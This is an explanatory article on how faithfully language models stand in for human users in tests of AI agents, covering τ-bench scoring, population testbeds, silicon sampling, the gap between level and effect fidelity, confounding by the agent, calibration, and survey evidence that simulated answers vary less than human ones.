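# How faithfully language models stand in for human users in tests of AI agents

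## What a simulated user is and why agent tests use one

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write text. It can do things such as look up an order, issue a refund or change a flight booking. Companies use such agents to deal with customers, and need to find out beforehand how an agent copes with them. Testing this requires a conversation partner who wants something, answers questions and reacts to what the agent does. In many current tests, a second language model plays that part. The model that plays the customer, patient or citizen is called the *simulated user*, and the system under test is the *candidate agent*. Whether an agent's score with a simulated user carries over to people depends on how closely the simulated user resembles them, and in which respects.

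### One task from τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and much later work reuses these tasks or copies their design. In one of the shop tasks, the simulated user plays a customer named Mei Davis, following an instruction that the candidate agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to raise both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction ends by describing her as in debt and sad today, "but very brief".

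The candidate agent starts with a written shop policy and fifteen tools. Seven tools change the shop's database, for instance by recording a return; the others look things up, do arithmetic or pass the customer to a human employee. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can get only one of the two things she wants.

The simulated user (GPT-4 in the original version) opens with a request. The agent then replies or calls a tool, up to a limit of thirty actions. Each reply goes back to the simulated user, whose input includes the instruction and the conversation so far but not the agent's tool calls. To succeed, the agent has to find Mei's account, look up her order and the cheaper variants, work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and process the return once she has chosen it. When the simulated user has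 no more requests, it writes a stop marker and the episode ends.

A program then computes the score, r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one prepared for the task, and 0 otherwise. In this task, the only change should be the return of the water bottle against a particular credit card. r_output is 1 if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both occur in the agent's messages, and 0 otherwise. The agent must therefore pass both checks to score 1, and its *success rate* is the average of r over tasks. Nobody has to judge the conversation, which keeps scoring cheap and consistent. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring has gaps. For example, an agent that processes the return without asking Mei to confirm has broken the policy and can still score 1. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions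 later audits that found further faults in the tasks and scoring of this first version.

Comparing databases works only if each task has one correct outcome, and this requirement strongly shapes the simulated user. If Mei's instruction had not specified a payment method, the simulated user might have named one card in the first run and another in the second, and no single final database would have been correct. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent against it, read the transcript and tightened the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They concede that tuning the instructions with one agent may have introduced bias.

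This procedure produces a customer who has already decided. Chen (2026) examined the prompt behind the τ-bench user in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. The model must follow its assigned instruction, reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and write the stop marker only once the conversation has satisfied the goal. Mei therefore cannot decide to keep the bottle or put off the return until next week. In Chen's terms, her willingness is exogenous, meaning that it is an input to the test, whereas a real customer's willingness can grow or fade as the agent talks. This may matter little for the return of a water bottle, but if the agent sells or raises funds, the test leaves out the outcome the agent is meant to influence. Paid human participants who act out an assigned goal have the same limitation, so replacing the simulated user with people does not by itself remove it.

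Yao and colleagues knew that their simulated user was imperfect in other ways. In one run it approved a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features. In another it agreed to exchange a single item, unaware that the shop's rules would then prevent a second exchange. They argue that real customers do such things too, and that the agent should be able to handle them. That may be right, but they tested no human customers, so they have no evidence that the model makes such mistakes as often as people do or at the same points.

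Newer tests keep the basic arrangement. The successor τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the simulated user and the agent can call tools, as a customer on a support line has to operate her own device. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer with predefined goals talks to an agent that searches, books, modifies and cancels across several service domains.

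### Playing the user and rating the agent

In τ-bench, the simulated user only talks to the agent. Other tests also have a language model rate the agent after the conversation, and Zhou and colleagues treat writing the user's turns and rating the agent as separate roles. The model typically fills in a questionnaire on whether the agent completed the task, how efficient it was, how human it seemed, and whether the user would use it again.

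Errors in simulating a user affect a test differently from errors in rating a conversation. A simulated user that volunteers every detail at once makes the agent's work easier, which changes the conversation that the test records. An over-generous rating gives the conversation too high a score without changing the conversation itself. A model may resemble people in one role and not the other, so evidence that it rates conversations as people do doesn't show that it converses as they do.

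### Older simulators and silicon samples

The idea of testing a dialogue system on an artificial user predates large language models. Zhou and colleagues and Yao and colleagues cite forerunners from the 2000s in which rules or statistical models produced the user's side of the conversation, often from a symbolic specification of what the user wanted. Researchers used these simulators largely to improve a system's policy for choosing its next move. With a language model, a few sentences of plain text are now enough to specify a user, and the same sentences yield different wording on every run.

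The idea of a simulated user also comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model could stand in for survey respondents. They turned each real respondent's background into a short backstory, gave it to GPT-3, and had the model answer as that person might. These "silicon subjects" formed a *silicon sample* that reproduced patterns of attitude found in American surveys, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. They limited the claim to US politics and did not extend it to predicting what a specific individual would say.

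GPT-3 is long out of date, but it is still unclear how well newer models match people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies. Some outcomes matched human data, but other studies reported distorted portrayals of groups and deviations across cultures. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT 5.4 and still found meaningful divergence from human samples.

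Agent tests and silicon sampling both use a *persona*, a description of the person the model is to play, covering age, job, temperament and perhaps a goal. Mei Davis's persona is rudimentary and consists of a name, a postcode, some debts and a curt manner.

### From one simulated user to a population

With enough personas, a tester can run the same task many times, each time with a different simulated user. Such a *population testbed* is meant to show how an agent's performance varies across the people it serves. An average over a few invented customers would hide that variation.

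Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, assembled 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive. Each record has places for 1,290 attributes, from age and region to risk tolerance and taste in food. Most records are synthetic. If a program drew every attribute independently it would produce incoherent people, so it draws them in order, each in the light of those on which it depends. The probability of a value v is proportional to a product of three terms,

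p(v | earlier attributes) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v),

where π is the value's frequency in the whole population, r raises or lowers that frequency given the attributes already drawn, and m is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others. For a North American whose first language is English, r makes native proficiency likelier, m excludes "no English", and "basic English" remains rare but possible.

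Other records come from Wikipedia biographies, Amazon review histories, surveys of software developers and of the American public, and 355 volunteers. Language models extract attributes from the free text and leave blank any that the text does not support. The public release contains about a million personas, about 600,000 of them from human sources.

Li, Hao and colleagues specify 1,010 tasks but ran their 18,189 trials on only eight of them. In one of the eight, each persona asks the same chatbot for a meal plan that suits its diet and then states how likely it is to follow the plan, so the simulated user both holds the conversation and judges the result. When GPT 5.5 played the personas, "empty nesters" appeared more likely to follow the plan than "career changers" (66% versus 46%). But the analysis covered 82 attributes, and none of the associations remained statistically significant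 after correction for that many comparisons.

Li, Hao and colleagues call each of their results a "persona-agent result" and say that a claim about people needs human validation on the same task. In their main behavioural check, Claude Opus 4.8 both played the personas and judged whether a persona's declared trait showed in its conduct (or stayed absent where the persona declared the opposite); 366 of 400 trials passed. That suggests that the model follows its description fairly well, though the count included no human verdicts. The check doesn't establish whether people who fit the description behave that way, and the team says it has not shown that its personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do. On a single product page, the share of personas choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% depending on which of three models played the same personas, so none of those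 shares can be read as a sales forecast.

Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, used this infrastructure to study questions that twelve industry partners wanted answered before releasing a product or policy to customers. The team overlaps with the one behind MatrAIx, so the study does not independently confirm that work. Most of the cases are surveys, but two test assistants, one for the home and one for the car. For the car assistant, the team paired each of 50 personas with a counterpart that had the same background and travel priorities. One persona in each pair states its preferences unprompted, while the other states them only when the assistant asks. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant met the preferences of the personas that volunteered them more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points across three models. This is a plausible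 weakness for a developer to investigate, and Zhu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test with people. Their error bars cover variation within the simulation but not any difference between simulated and real users.

A team's choice of personas also limits what it can conclude. Zhu and colleagues match some cohorts to data on a real population. They build others with groups of equal size, extra members of a rare group, as much variety as possible, or a disproportionate number of people who face difficulties. A cohort full of patients who cannot afford treatment is a sensible way to look for failures in a health service, but the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of how often the service fails overall.

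*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates households at a larger scale but has no candidate agent to test, so it is closer to a related method than an example of a population testbed. The team built 500 million household personas from survey data and ran 12 million of them. For each household, a small model trained on financial survey answers chose whether to defer a large purchase or finance half or all of it, and an accounting program calculated the next twelve months of cash and debt. All 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over deferred the purchase under both spending limits. The team treats this result as a behaviour of its model that should be checked against observed demand before anyone uses it in a forecast.

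It also compared its models' forecasts directly with the recorded spending of 1,060 real households. Its best model had a slightly smaller average error than a textbook model of a rational consumer, though its mean forecast was 19.7% too low. The compact model used for the 12-million-persona run did much worse, and the size of the run did not correct this. Its average error was about 72,400 yuan a year, against 52,400 for assuming that each household kept spending as before.

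### Why testers accept a stand-in

Chen notes that people are expensive and slow to recruit, and hard to standardise. In 2024, a τ-bench shop task cost Yao and colleagues 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated user. Li, Hao and colleagues write that recruitment and scheduling for a human study may take weeks, while simulated trials run in parallel return a first result in hours.

Repeatability is perhaps the stronger argument for simulating users. A developer who changes an agent can test the new version with exactly the same instructions and personas as the old one. Developers can also measure reliability by repeating a task many times, whereas a human participant could hardly hold the same conversation eight times without learning from it. Yao and colleagues introduced the metric pass^k to measure the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k independent attempts. If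 an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Six successes in eight runs give 75% for k = 1 but only 15/28, or 54%, for k = 2. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all of eight attempts.

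Testing with simulated users also avoids the harm an untested agent can do, such as misleading a patient or losing a customer. One of the partners of Zhu and colleagues wanted to learn how clients would react to revised contract terms without straining client relationships. Simulation also lets testers imitate people who are hard to recruit, such as specialist clinicians, and vary one attribute of a user while holding the rest fixed.

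Li, Hao and colleagues argue that a simulated population can be useful without being a perfect model of people, because a varied one can still expose failures before release. This is persuasive for finding faults, since an agent that issues a wrong refund to a simulated customer has made an error regardless of who asked. Estimating how often real customers would encounter the fault requires simulated users to behave more like real ones, and there are four suspected mismatches between them.

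Simulated people may differ from one another less than real people do (*variance compression*). In an extreme case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly described a 70–30 split between two answers but gave the same answer 200 times in a row when asked for one at a time. Simulated people may also exaggerate whatever outsiders think typical of a group and miss what is particular to the individual (*caricature*). They may volunteer information, stay polite and remain in the conversation more than people do (*over-cooperation*), as Zhou and colleagues observed when they put human participants through the τ-bench tasks. And they may answer more correctly than the people they stand for (*hyper-accuracy*), so the agent seldom has to deal with a user who has misunderstood something.

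## Theory: what must match before a simulated result holds for people

How much these mismatches matter depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer who plans to replace agent B with agent A usually wants to know what difference the replacement would make to real users. For any one user, let Y(A) be 1 if the task would succeed with agent A and 0 if it would fail, and define Y(B) in the same way. The quantity wanted is then

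τ = E[Y(A) − Y(B)],

where E stands for the average over the population that the agent will serve. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. A company can estimate it by assigning real customers to A or B at random, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the agent. Simulated users seem to offer an even cleaner comparison, since the same persona can meet both agents with no memory of the other conversation. But the difference in simulated success rates equals τ only under fairly demanding conditions.

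### Levels and effects

Simulated users have *level fidelity* if they show a behaviour as often as people do, and *effect fidelity* if they change their behaviour as much as people do when the agent changes. Suppose that real customers succeed 60% of the time with agent A and 50% with agent B. One simulator produces customers who are slightly too easy to serve, which adds 10 points to both rates and leaves the difference between the agents unchanged. Another produces customers who volunteer every relevant fact. Agent A gains only 5 points because it asks for missing details anyway, while agent B gains 20 because it never asks and depends on what users mention. The second simulator therefore ranks B above A, at 70% to 65%, when real customers do better with A.

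| Who talks to the agents | Success with A | Success with B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Customers who are too easy to serve | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Customers who volunteer everything | 65% | 70% | −5 |

The simulated gap is the real gap plus the difference between the simulator's errors on the two agents. Equal errors cancel, so the easy customers give the right gap even though both of their success rates are wrong. The customers who volunteer everything give a gap of 10 + (5 − 20) = −5 points, so the developer keeps the worse agent. Checking both simulators against people on agent A alone would not have helped, because the customers who volunteer everything give a success rate of 65% on A, which is closer to the real rate than the easy customers' 70%.

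If a simulation exactly reproduced the score each of two agents gets with people, it would also reproduce the gap between them, but approximately correct scores don't guarantee the right gap. If one agent's simulated score is 5 points too high and the other's is 5 points too low, a real gap of 10 points becomes 0 or 20.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) looked for this divergence in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned people to a control group or one of eleven interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and action in a task where participants could earn up to eight planted trees. Li and Ji had three language models answer as each participant. The models' error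 on individual answers was 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than that of two regressions fitted to human data (23.0 and 23.7). Their error on the effects of the interventions was 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice that of the regressions.

Li and Ji also chose prompts by comparing simulated and real answers in the control group, as a practitioner without experimental results would have to. The prompt with the lowest individual error, which showed the model how six similar people had answered, made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

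These were lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) filling in questionnaires, so the size of the errors may not carry over to stronger models or to conversations with an agent. The two kinds of error can diverge because individual error largely reflects how unpredictable individuals are, and misses in both directions cancel in a group average. An error shared by everyone in one condition may add little to the individual error, but it shifts the estimated effect by its full amount.

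### Bias that more users do not remove

Running more simulated users reduces only part of the error. For an average over n independent simulated conversations,

expected squared error = bias² + v/n,

where v is the variance between conversations. The second term shrinks as n grows and the first stays where it is. In the example with customers who volunteer everything, 100 conversations per agent would typically give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −18 to +8 points, and a careful developer would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 per agent, the interval would narrow to about −6.3 to −3.7. The developer would now feel sure that B is better, although A is better by 10 points.

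Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured the point at which a larger simulated sample stops helping. They simulated answers on party preference, immigration and religion, as well as reactions on Chinese social media to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. They compared simulated and real answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap at all. As they added simulated individuals, the distance fell quickly, then levelled off above zero at around 50 to 100. When they drew larger samples of real answers instead, the distance kept falling towards zero, so the gap that remains between the simulated and real samples is bias.

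More detailed personas reduced this bias overall, but not reliably. When Wang and colleagues added profile information in steps, accuracy on individuals and the match to the population moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps. In one case, extra information made a large Qwen3 model better at predicting individual views on immigration, but the share of simulated people who answered "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% among real respondents.

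The plateau comes from survey-style tasks, and an agent test with a different outcome may need more conversations before bias dominates. A very large population is still useful because it contains enough members of rare groups to examine separately, though each group's result has its own bias.

### When a different agent produces a different user

A fair comparison of two agents needs the simulated user to be the same person in both conversations. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulation doesn't guarantee this. A persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in its input, including what the agent says. In the paper's example, the persona says only that the user is a 30-year-old man, and he talks to one of two health coaches whose prompts differ by one line. The model may play him as a serious athlete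 if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as someone less active if the coach speaks more generally.

A real man's body is the same whichever coach he gets. But a language model simulating him has learned from text in which athletes are more likely to have technical conversations about exercise, so technical talk from the coach is evidence that the user is an athlete. Lin and colleagues therefore consider such an experiment closer to an observational study, in which people have chosen their own coach, than to a randomised trial.

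To state this exactly, write L for the attributes that the persona specifies and X for all the attributes of the person, including those it omits. A randomised trial averages outcomes over P(X | L), which is the same mix of people for both agents. The simulation averages over P(X | a, L), a mix that can vary with the agent a. The true effect is then

τ = τ_obs − δ,

where τ_obs is the simulated difference. The correction δ is the change in outcome that comes from swapping one mix of people for the other while keeping the agent fixed, averaged over the two agents.

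Suppose that half of 30-year-old men are athletes, and that athletes are satisfied 80% of the time and other men 40%, whichever of two coaches they have. Both coaches then satisfy 60% of real clients. If one coach's technical talk raises the simulated share of athletes to 70% and the other's general talk lowers it to 30%, the simulated satisfaction rates become 68% and 52%. The simulated difference between the coaches (τ_obs) is 16 points and the real difference (τ) is zero, so the error (δ) is 16 points, even though the model has the correct satisfaction rate for each type of man.

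Lin and colleagues test for this drift by asking simulated users about things that the conversation could not have changed. In one experiment, users with a given age and sex talked to an agent instructed to discuss a book or film with either a positive or a negative bias. The team then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. For most models, the answers differed noticeably between the two conditions. The two smallest and oldest models drifted very little in the film test. Lin and colleagues suspect that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from context, in which case better models alone will not solve the problem.

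Adding the same extra details to the persona in both conditions often reduced the drift, especially when the details related to what was being tested. Generic details such as region, income and education sometimes increased it at first. Lin and colleagues did not check the adjusted effects against human results, so a stable estimate may still be wrong.

Gui and Toubia raised this problem earlier in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). In an example that *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) takes from their work, a model told that a product's price is high also infers that competitors charge high prices, so the simulated shopper faces a different market as well as a different price. Gui and Toubia attribute the problem partly to hiding the experimental design from the model, which leaves the prompt ambiguous. More detailed prompts can reduce the confounding, but they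 may also make the situation less like the one real people face.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related error in simulators trained on logs of real conversations. Developers commonly have a program read each finished conversation and attach a label such as "frustrated user", then train a model to reproduce the user's messages given that label. But the agent in the logged conversation may have caused the frustration with unhelpful answers. When a tester requests a frustrated user for a new agent, the simulated user can become angry no matter how well the new agent performs.

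In their numerical example, a shopping assistant's customers buy 80% of the time if it recommends one item and 20% of the time if it recommends another. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "purchase". A new assistant always recommends the item that sells better, so real customers would buy 80% of the time. A simulator that assigns the purchase label at the logged rate still produces purchases in 50% of conversations. It has perfect level fidelity for the old assistant but no effect fidelity, because the simulator shows no improvement when the real one is 30 percentage points.

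Tennenholtz and colleagues propose keeping the outcome out of the user's description. A tester can specify traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and let frustration arise or subside in response to the agent. The simulator can also update the user's mood and goal at every turn, using only what has happened so far. If the tester still needs a label for the whole conversation, developers can include the agent's instructions in the simulator's training data so that the simulator learns how users respond to different agents.

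The team tried this on conversations about buying shoes, training on nine assistants and testing on four others. With a very terse new assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message, and their rate of negative sentiment was 11.9%. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per message, with a rate of 26.8%. A simulator that combined turn-by-turn updating with the agent's instructions wrote 11.8 words, with a rate of 12.2%. This is strong evidence that the method transfers to new conversational styles within one product category, though word counts and sentiment don't establish that success rates would transfer too. Testers also lose some control, since they can request an impatient user but can't guarantee that the user will get angry.

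### Validation by resemblance and by calibration

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of justifying conclusions about people drawn from simulated data. In one, which the paper calls heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human results are similar in one setting, then rely on simulation alone in a related one. For example, a developer might check simulated users against people on the current agent, then use only the simulated users to judge the next version.

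Hullman and colleagues draw on econometrics to set out two conditions for a simulated result to hold for people. First, the test scenarios must not occur in the model's training data, or a good match may reflect memorisation and disappear on new scenarios. Such overlap is hard to rule out for a public benchmark such as τ-bench when the model's developer doesn't disclose the training data. Second, the model's errors must leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which high accuracy does not ensure. In a demonstration they cite, predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Such bias arises when errors correlate with the variable under study. In a comparison of agents A and B, that variable is the agent, so the average error must be the same for both. Hullman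 and colleagues observe that a researcher who could be confident of this would no longer need the simulation.

*Statistical calibration* can work even if the model is inaccurate or biased. Researchers collect human results for a sample of cases, simulate the same cases, and use the observed errors to correct estimates from a larger simulated sample. The human cases must come from the same population as the simulated ones, or researchers must be able to reweight them to match. The model must not have trained on the human cases, and there must be enough of them to estimate the error reliably.

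For a comparison of two agents, this generally means people have to use both. In the example with customers who volunteer everything, a developer with human data only for B would find that B's simulated rate was 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from both simulated rates would give 45% for A and 50% for B, and the ranking would still be wrong. Calibration has also done little so far to reduce the amount of human data needed. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. Calibration is therefore the sounder method for agent tests, but it removes much of the convenience that made simulation attractive.

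### Errors among interacting users

If a thousand simulated customers each talk to the agent alone, one customer's odd behaviour affects only one conversation, and random oddities tend to cancel in the average. In some population testbeds, simulated users also respond to one another's output. *AI Behavioral Science* warns that errors can then compound instead of averaging out.

Suppose real customers who hear of a loophole in a refund policy each tell an average of 0.9 others, while simulated customers tell 1.1. If 100 customers start the rumour, the tenth round of telling reaches about 35 new people in the real population and about 259 in the simulated one. The rumour dies out among real customers but keeps growing in the simulation, even though the error in each customer's behaviour might look tolerable in a one-to-one test.

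A single conversation has some of this feedback too, because the agent replies to what the simulated user has written. In the shoe-shopping tests, Tennenholtz and colleagues compared how much the total length of users' messages varied in simulated and real conversations. With the standard simulator, the variance was 1.76 times the human value in two-turn conversations and 4.89 times in five-turn ones. Their corrected simulator stayed close to the human value throughout, so errors don't have to compound.

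According to *AI Behavioral Science*, most studies that find language models accurate have used fixed questions in structured settings, so they provide little evidence about interacting groups. The paper recommends checking simulations of groups against experiments in which people interacted with one another, and reporting accuracy separately for individuals and for the group.

### Where weaker conditions suffice

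Developers often use simulated users for purposes that don't require an estimate of τ, such as finding faults, where a single plausible conversation can expose an error. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence, because the simulated users may never have done what would trigger one.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) applies the same idea to the design of studies with human participants. Researchers have a model answer as people from different demographic groups, then read its reasoning for signs that a question can be interpreted in several ways. They don't use the simulated answers to predict the study's result. Hullman and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, but this matters less when the researcher can reread the question and judge whether it is ambiguous.

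Researchers can also use simulation for exploration, by simulating many candidate designs and testing only the most promising ones on people. Hullman and colleagues call this *simulate-then-validate*. A biased simulation may lead researchers to waste a human study on a poor candidate or discard a good one, but they still base their conclusions on the human study.

A simulator ranks two agents correctly as long as its errors on them differ by less than the real gap between them. The simulated customers who volunteer everything shift the comparison 15 points toward B, so they would still have identified A as the better agent if its real advantage had been 25 points instead of 10. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Simulated users are therefore more trustworthy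 for telling a good agent from a poor one than for choosing between two similar versions, which is the more common decision late in development.

Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, offers a more formal defence. He considers a developer's method for improving a system, which learns from test results. If the method receives only aggregate results, and the evaluation depends only on the submission and not on which method produced it, then replacing people with personas is equivalent, for the method, to changing the test population, as when a test moves from New York to Jakarta. Telling two methods apart is then a matter of running enough persona evaluations. But an agent that does better in Jakarta may do worse in New York, and testing it on more people in Jakarta would not show whether it does.

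## Comparisons with survey data: how much human variety is lost

Surveys are the easiest place to measure variance compression, because they record the answers of thousands of people along with their age, education, religion and other characteristics. Researchers build a silicon sample with one persona for each respondent, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the real ones. The usual measure is

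R = s_simulated / s_human,

where s is the standard deviation of the answers to a question, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. If R is 1, the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an R of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the variance remains.

R measures how much the answers vary, but not whether each answer is matched to the right person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling the simulated answers among the personas would leave the spread unchanged while attaching almost every answer to the wrong person.

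### A quarter of the spread in Singapore

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* applies this design to 2,012 people in Singapore who took part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The team described each respondent to GPT-5.4 through 14 characteristics, including age, ethnicity, job and the language spoken at home. The model then answered 27 questions as that person, 30 times each. Eight questions concern the effects of immigration. The other 19 ask how justifiable things such as divorce or tax evasion are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

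The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 human standard deviations, which the team considers moderately faithful. The simulated spread was far too small overall, and it was smaller than the human spread on all 27 questions. R averaged 0.24 when the model answered the questionnaire piece by piece and 0.23 when it answered all at once. The table gives the piece-by-piece results for six of the moral questions.

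| Is it justifiable? | Real mean | Simulated mean | Real SD | Simulated SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.48 | 0.48 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |

On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For theft, this is a fairly small error, because a real mean of 1.33 on a scale that starts at 1 implies that at least two-thirds of real respondents answered 1, as all the simulated ones did. For benefits fraud, a real mean of 2.51 implies that at least one in six real respondents answered above 1, but no simulated respondent did.

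The model's answers varied most realistically on homosexuality, where they kept 70% of the real standard deviation (about half of the variance). The team suggests that the model has learned that this is the one moral issue actively dividing Singapore. But the survey shows people just as divided over the death penalty, where the model kept only 21% of the standard deviation. Perhaps the model mainly reproduces disagreements that people write about a lot rather than keep to themselves, though the study didn't test this.

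### Results from other populations

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the same international survey. Three models, all different from those tested in Singapore, produced an R between 0.40 and 0.56. Özkan also withheld the respondents' party preferences and had personas vote in a past national election. The largest party won 88.0% of the simulated vote, compared with 42.6% in the actual election.

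In a further experiment, groups of 40 personas each chose one of several reactions to a scenario. On average, 69% of a group chose the same reaction. When Özkan instead asked the model directly how the population would divide, it estimated that only 36% would choose the most popular option. No people answered these scenarios, so the gap shows only that the two ways of questioning the model give different results, not that the second is right. The personas agreed most when one option looked like the sensible choice, but they also agreed heavily on matters of taste, with 96% giving the same answer to a question about food.

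*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found milder compression in Taiwan, using three models that were given much more information. Each persona included the respondent's own answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, and the prompt also stated how the whole population had answered the questions the models had to predict. R averaged 0.67 to 0.85 over 14 such questions. It was close to 1 for how much people liked the ruling party, but below 0.5 in all three models for whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament.

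Ahn and colleagues reanalysed simulated answers from four public datasets and found median ratios of 0.49, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.99. The 0.99 is based on four questions from an American election survey, answered by the models used in the original silicon-sample study. Özkan cites a study of digital twins (simulated respondents each built from one real person's earlier answers) in which 154 of 164 outcomes had too little spread. How much variety is lost depends on the question, the model and the persona, but the finding that simulated answers vary less than human ones is about as stable as any in this literature.

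Simulated answers can vary realistically on every question and still combine in ways that real people's answers don't. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares whole sets of answers to measure how well a simulated sample covers the range of real respondents. Every model did worse than a human sample and worse than a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that draws answers at random while preserving how often each answer occurs and how answers to different questions are correlated. Under the study's main settings, the models also did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently, which made a simulated person's opinions unrelated to one another.

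*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that when respondents could tick several options, simulated respondents never chose some of them. In an agent test, the equivalent would be a kind of request that real customers make but simulated customers never do.

### Less spread, but in the right places

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's actual answers averaged 2.17. For the models' predictions, it ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna (60% lower) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24% lower).

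Powdthavee's main question was whether the models lose spread evenly. Among real people, life satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the better off. If the standard deviations in two income groups are 3 and 2, and a model produces 1.5 and 1, it has halved the spread but correctly placed half as much variation again in the first group. To compare patterns of this kind, Powdthavee divided each group's standard deviation by the average for the same source:

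D_j = SD_j / Σ_k w_k SD_k,

where j is the income group and w_k is the share of real respondents in group k. Any uniform shrinkage cancels out of this ratio.

All six models reproduced much of the human pattern of variation. In the lowest of ten income groups, real satisfaction varied 45% more than average, and Claude's predictions varied 58% more than Claude's own average. In the seventh group, real satisfaction varied 15% less than average, and Claude's predictions varied 17% less. The models also correctly predicted more variation among the unemployed than among people in work, and more among people who felt they had little control over their lives.

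Statistical tests still found that every model differed from the human pattern, and in the highest income group Claude's spread was 22% above its average, while the real spread was about average. The results also cover only one question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* looked instead at which opinions go together in Singapore. For pairs of immigration questions, the strength of the simulated associations had a correlation of only 0.28 with the strength of the real ones when the model answered piece by piece, and 0.42 when it answered all at once.

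Powdthavee altered 2,000 of the profiles to find out where the income pattern comes from. When he changed only a person's stated income, Claude predicted higher satisfaction for higher incomes, but the spread did not steadily fall. When he deleted income, the pattern in the spread barely changed. The model therefore seems to draw the pattern from other details in the profile, such as employment and material hardship, which suggests that personas with few such details would not reproduce it.

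Vaid and Whillans (2026) found a similar pattern for variation over time in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*. They had 34 models rate the engagement, creativity and trust of 300 invented employees over six working days, and compared the ratings with published norms for people. Twenty-six of the models divided the variation realistically between lasting differences among employees and day-to-day changes in each employee, but the models generally failed to reproduce the distributions of people's ratings.

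A simulated population may therefore help someone testing an agent to identify the groups whose experiences vary most, and so where to recruit human participants first. It does not show how many people in those groups fare badly. Rescaling the results would not fix this, because there is no single factor to rescale by. The loss in Powdthavee's study depended heavily on the model, and in Singapore GPT-5.4 kept between 0% and 70% of the spread, depending on the question.

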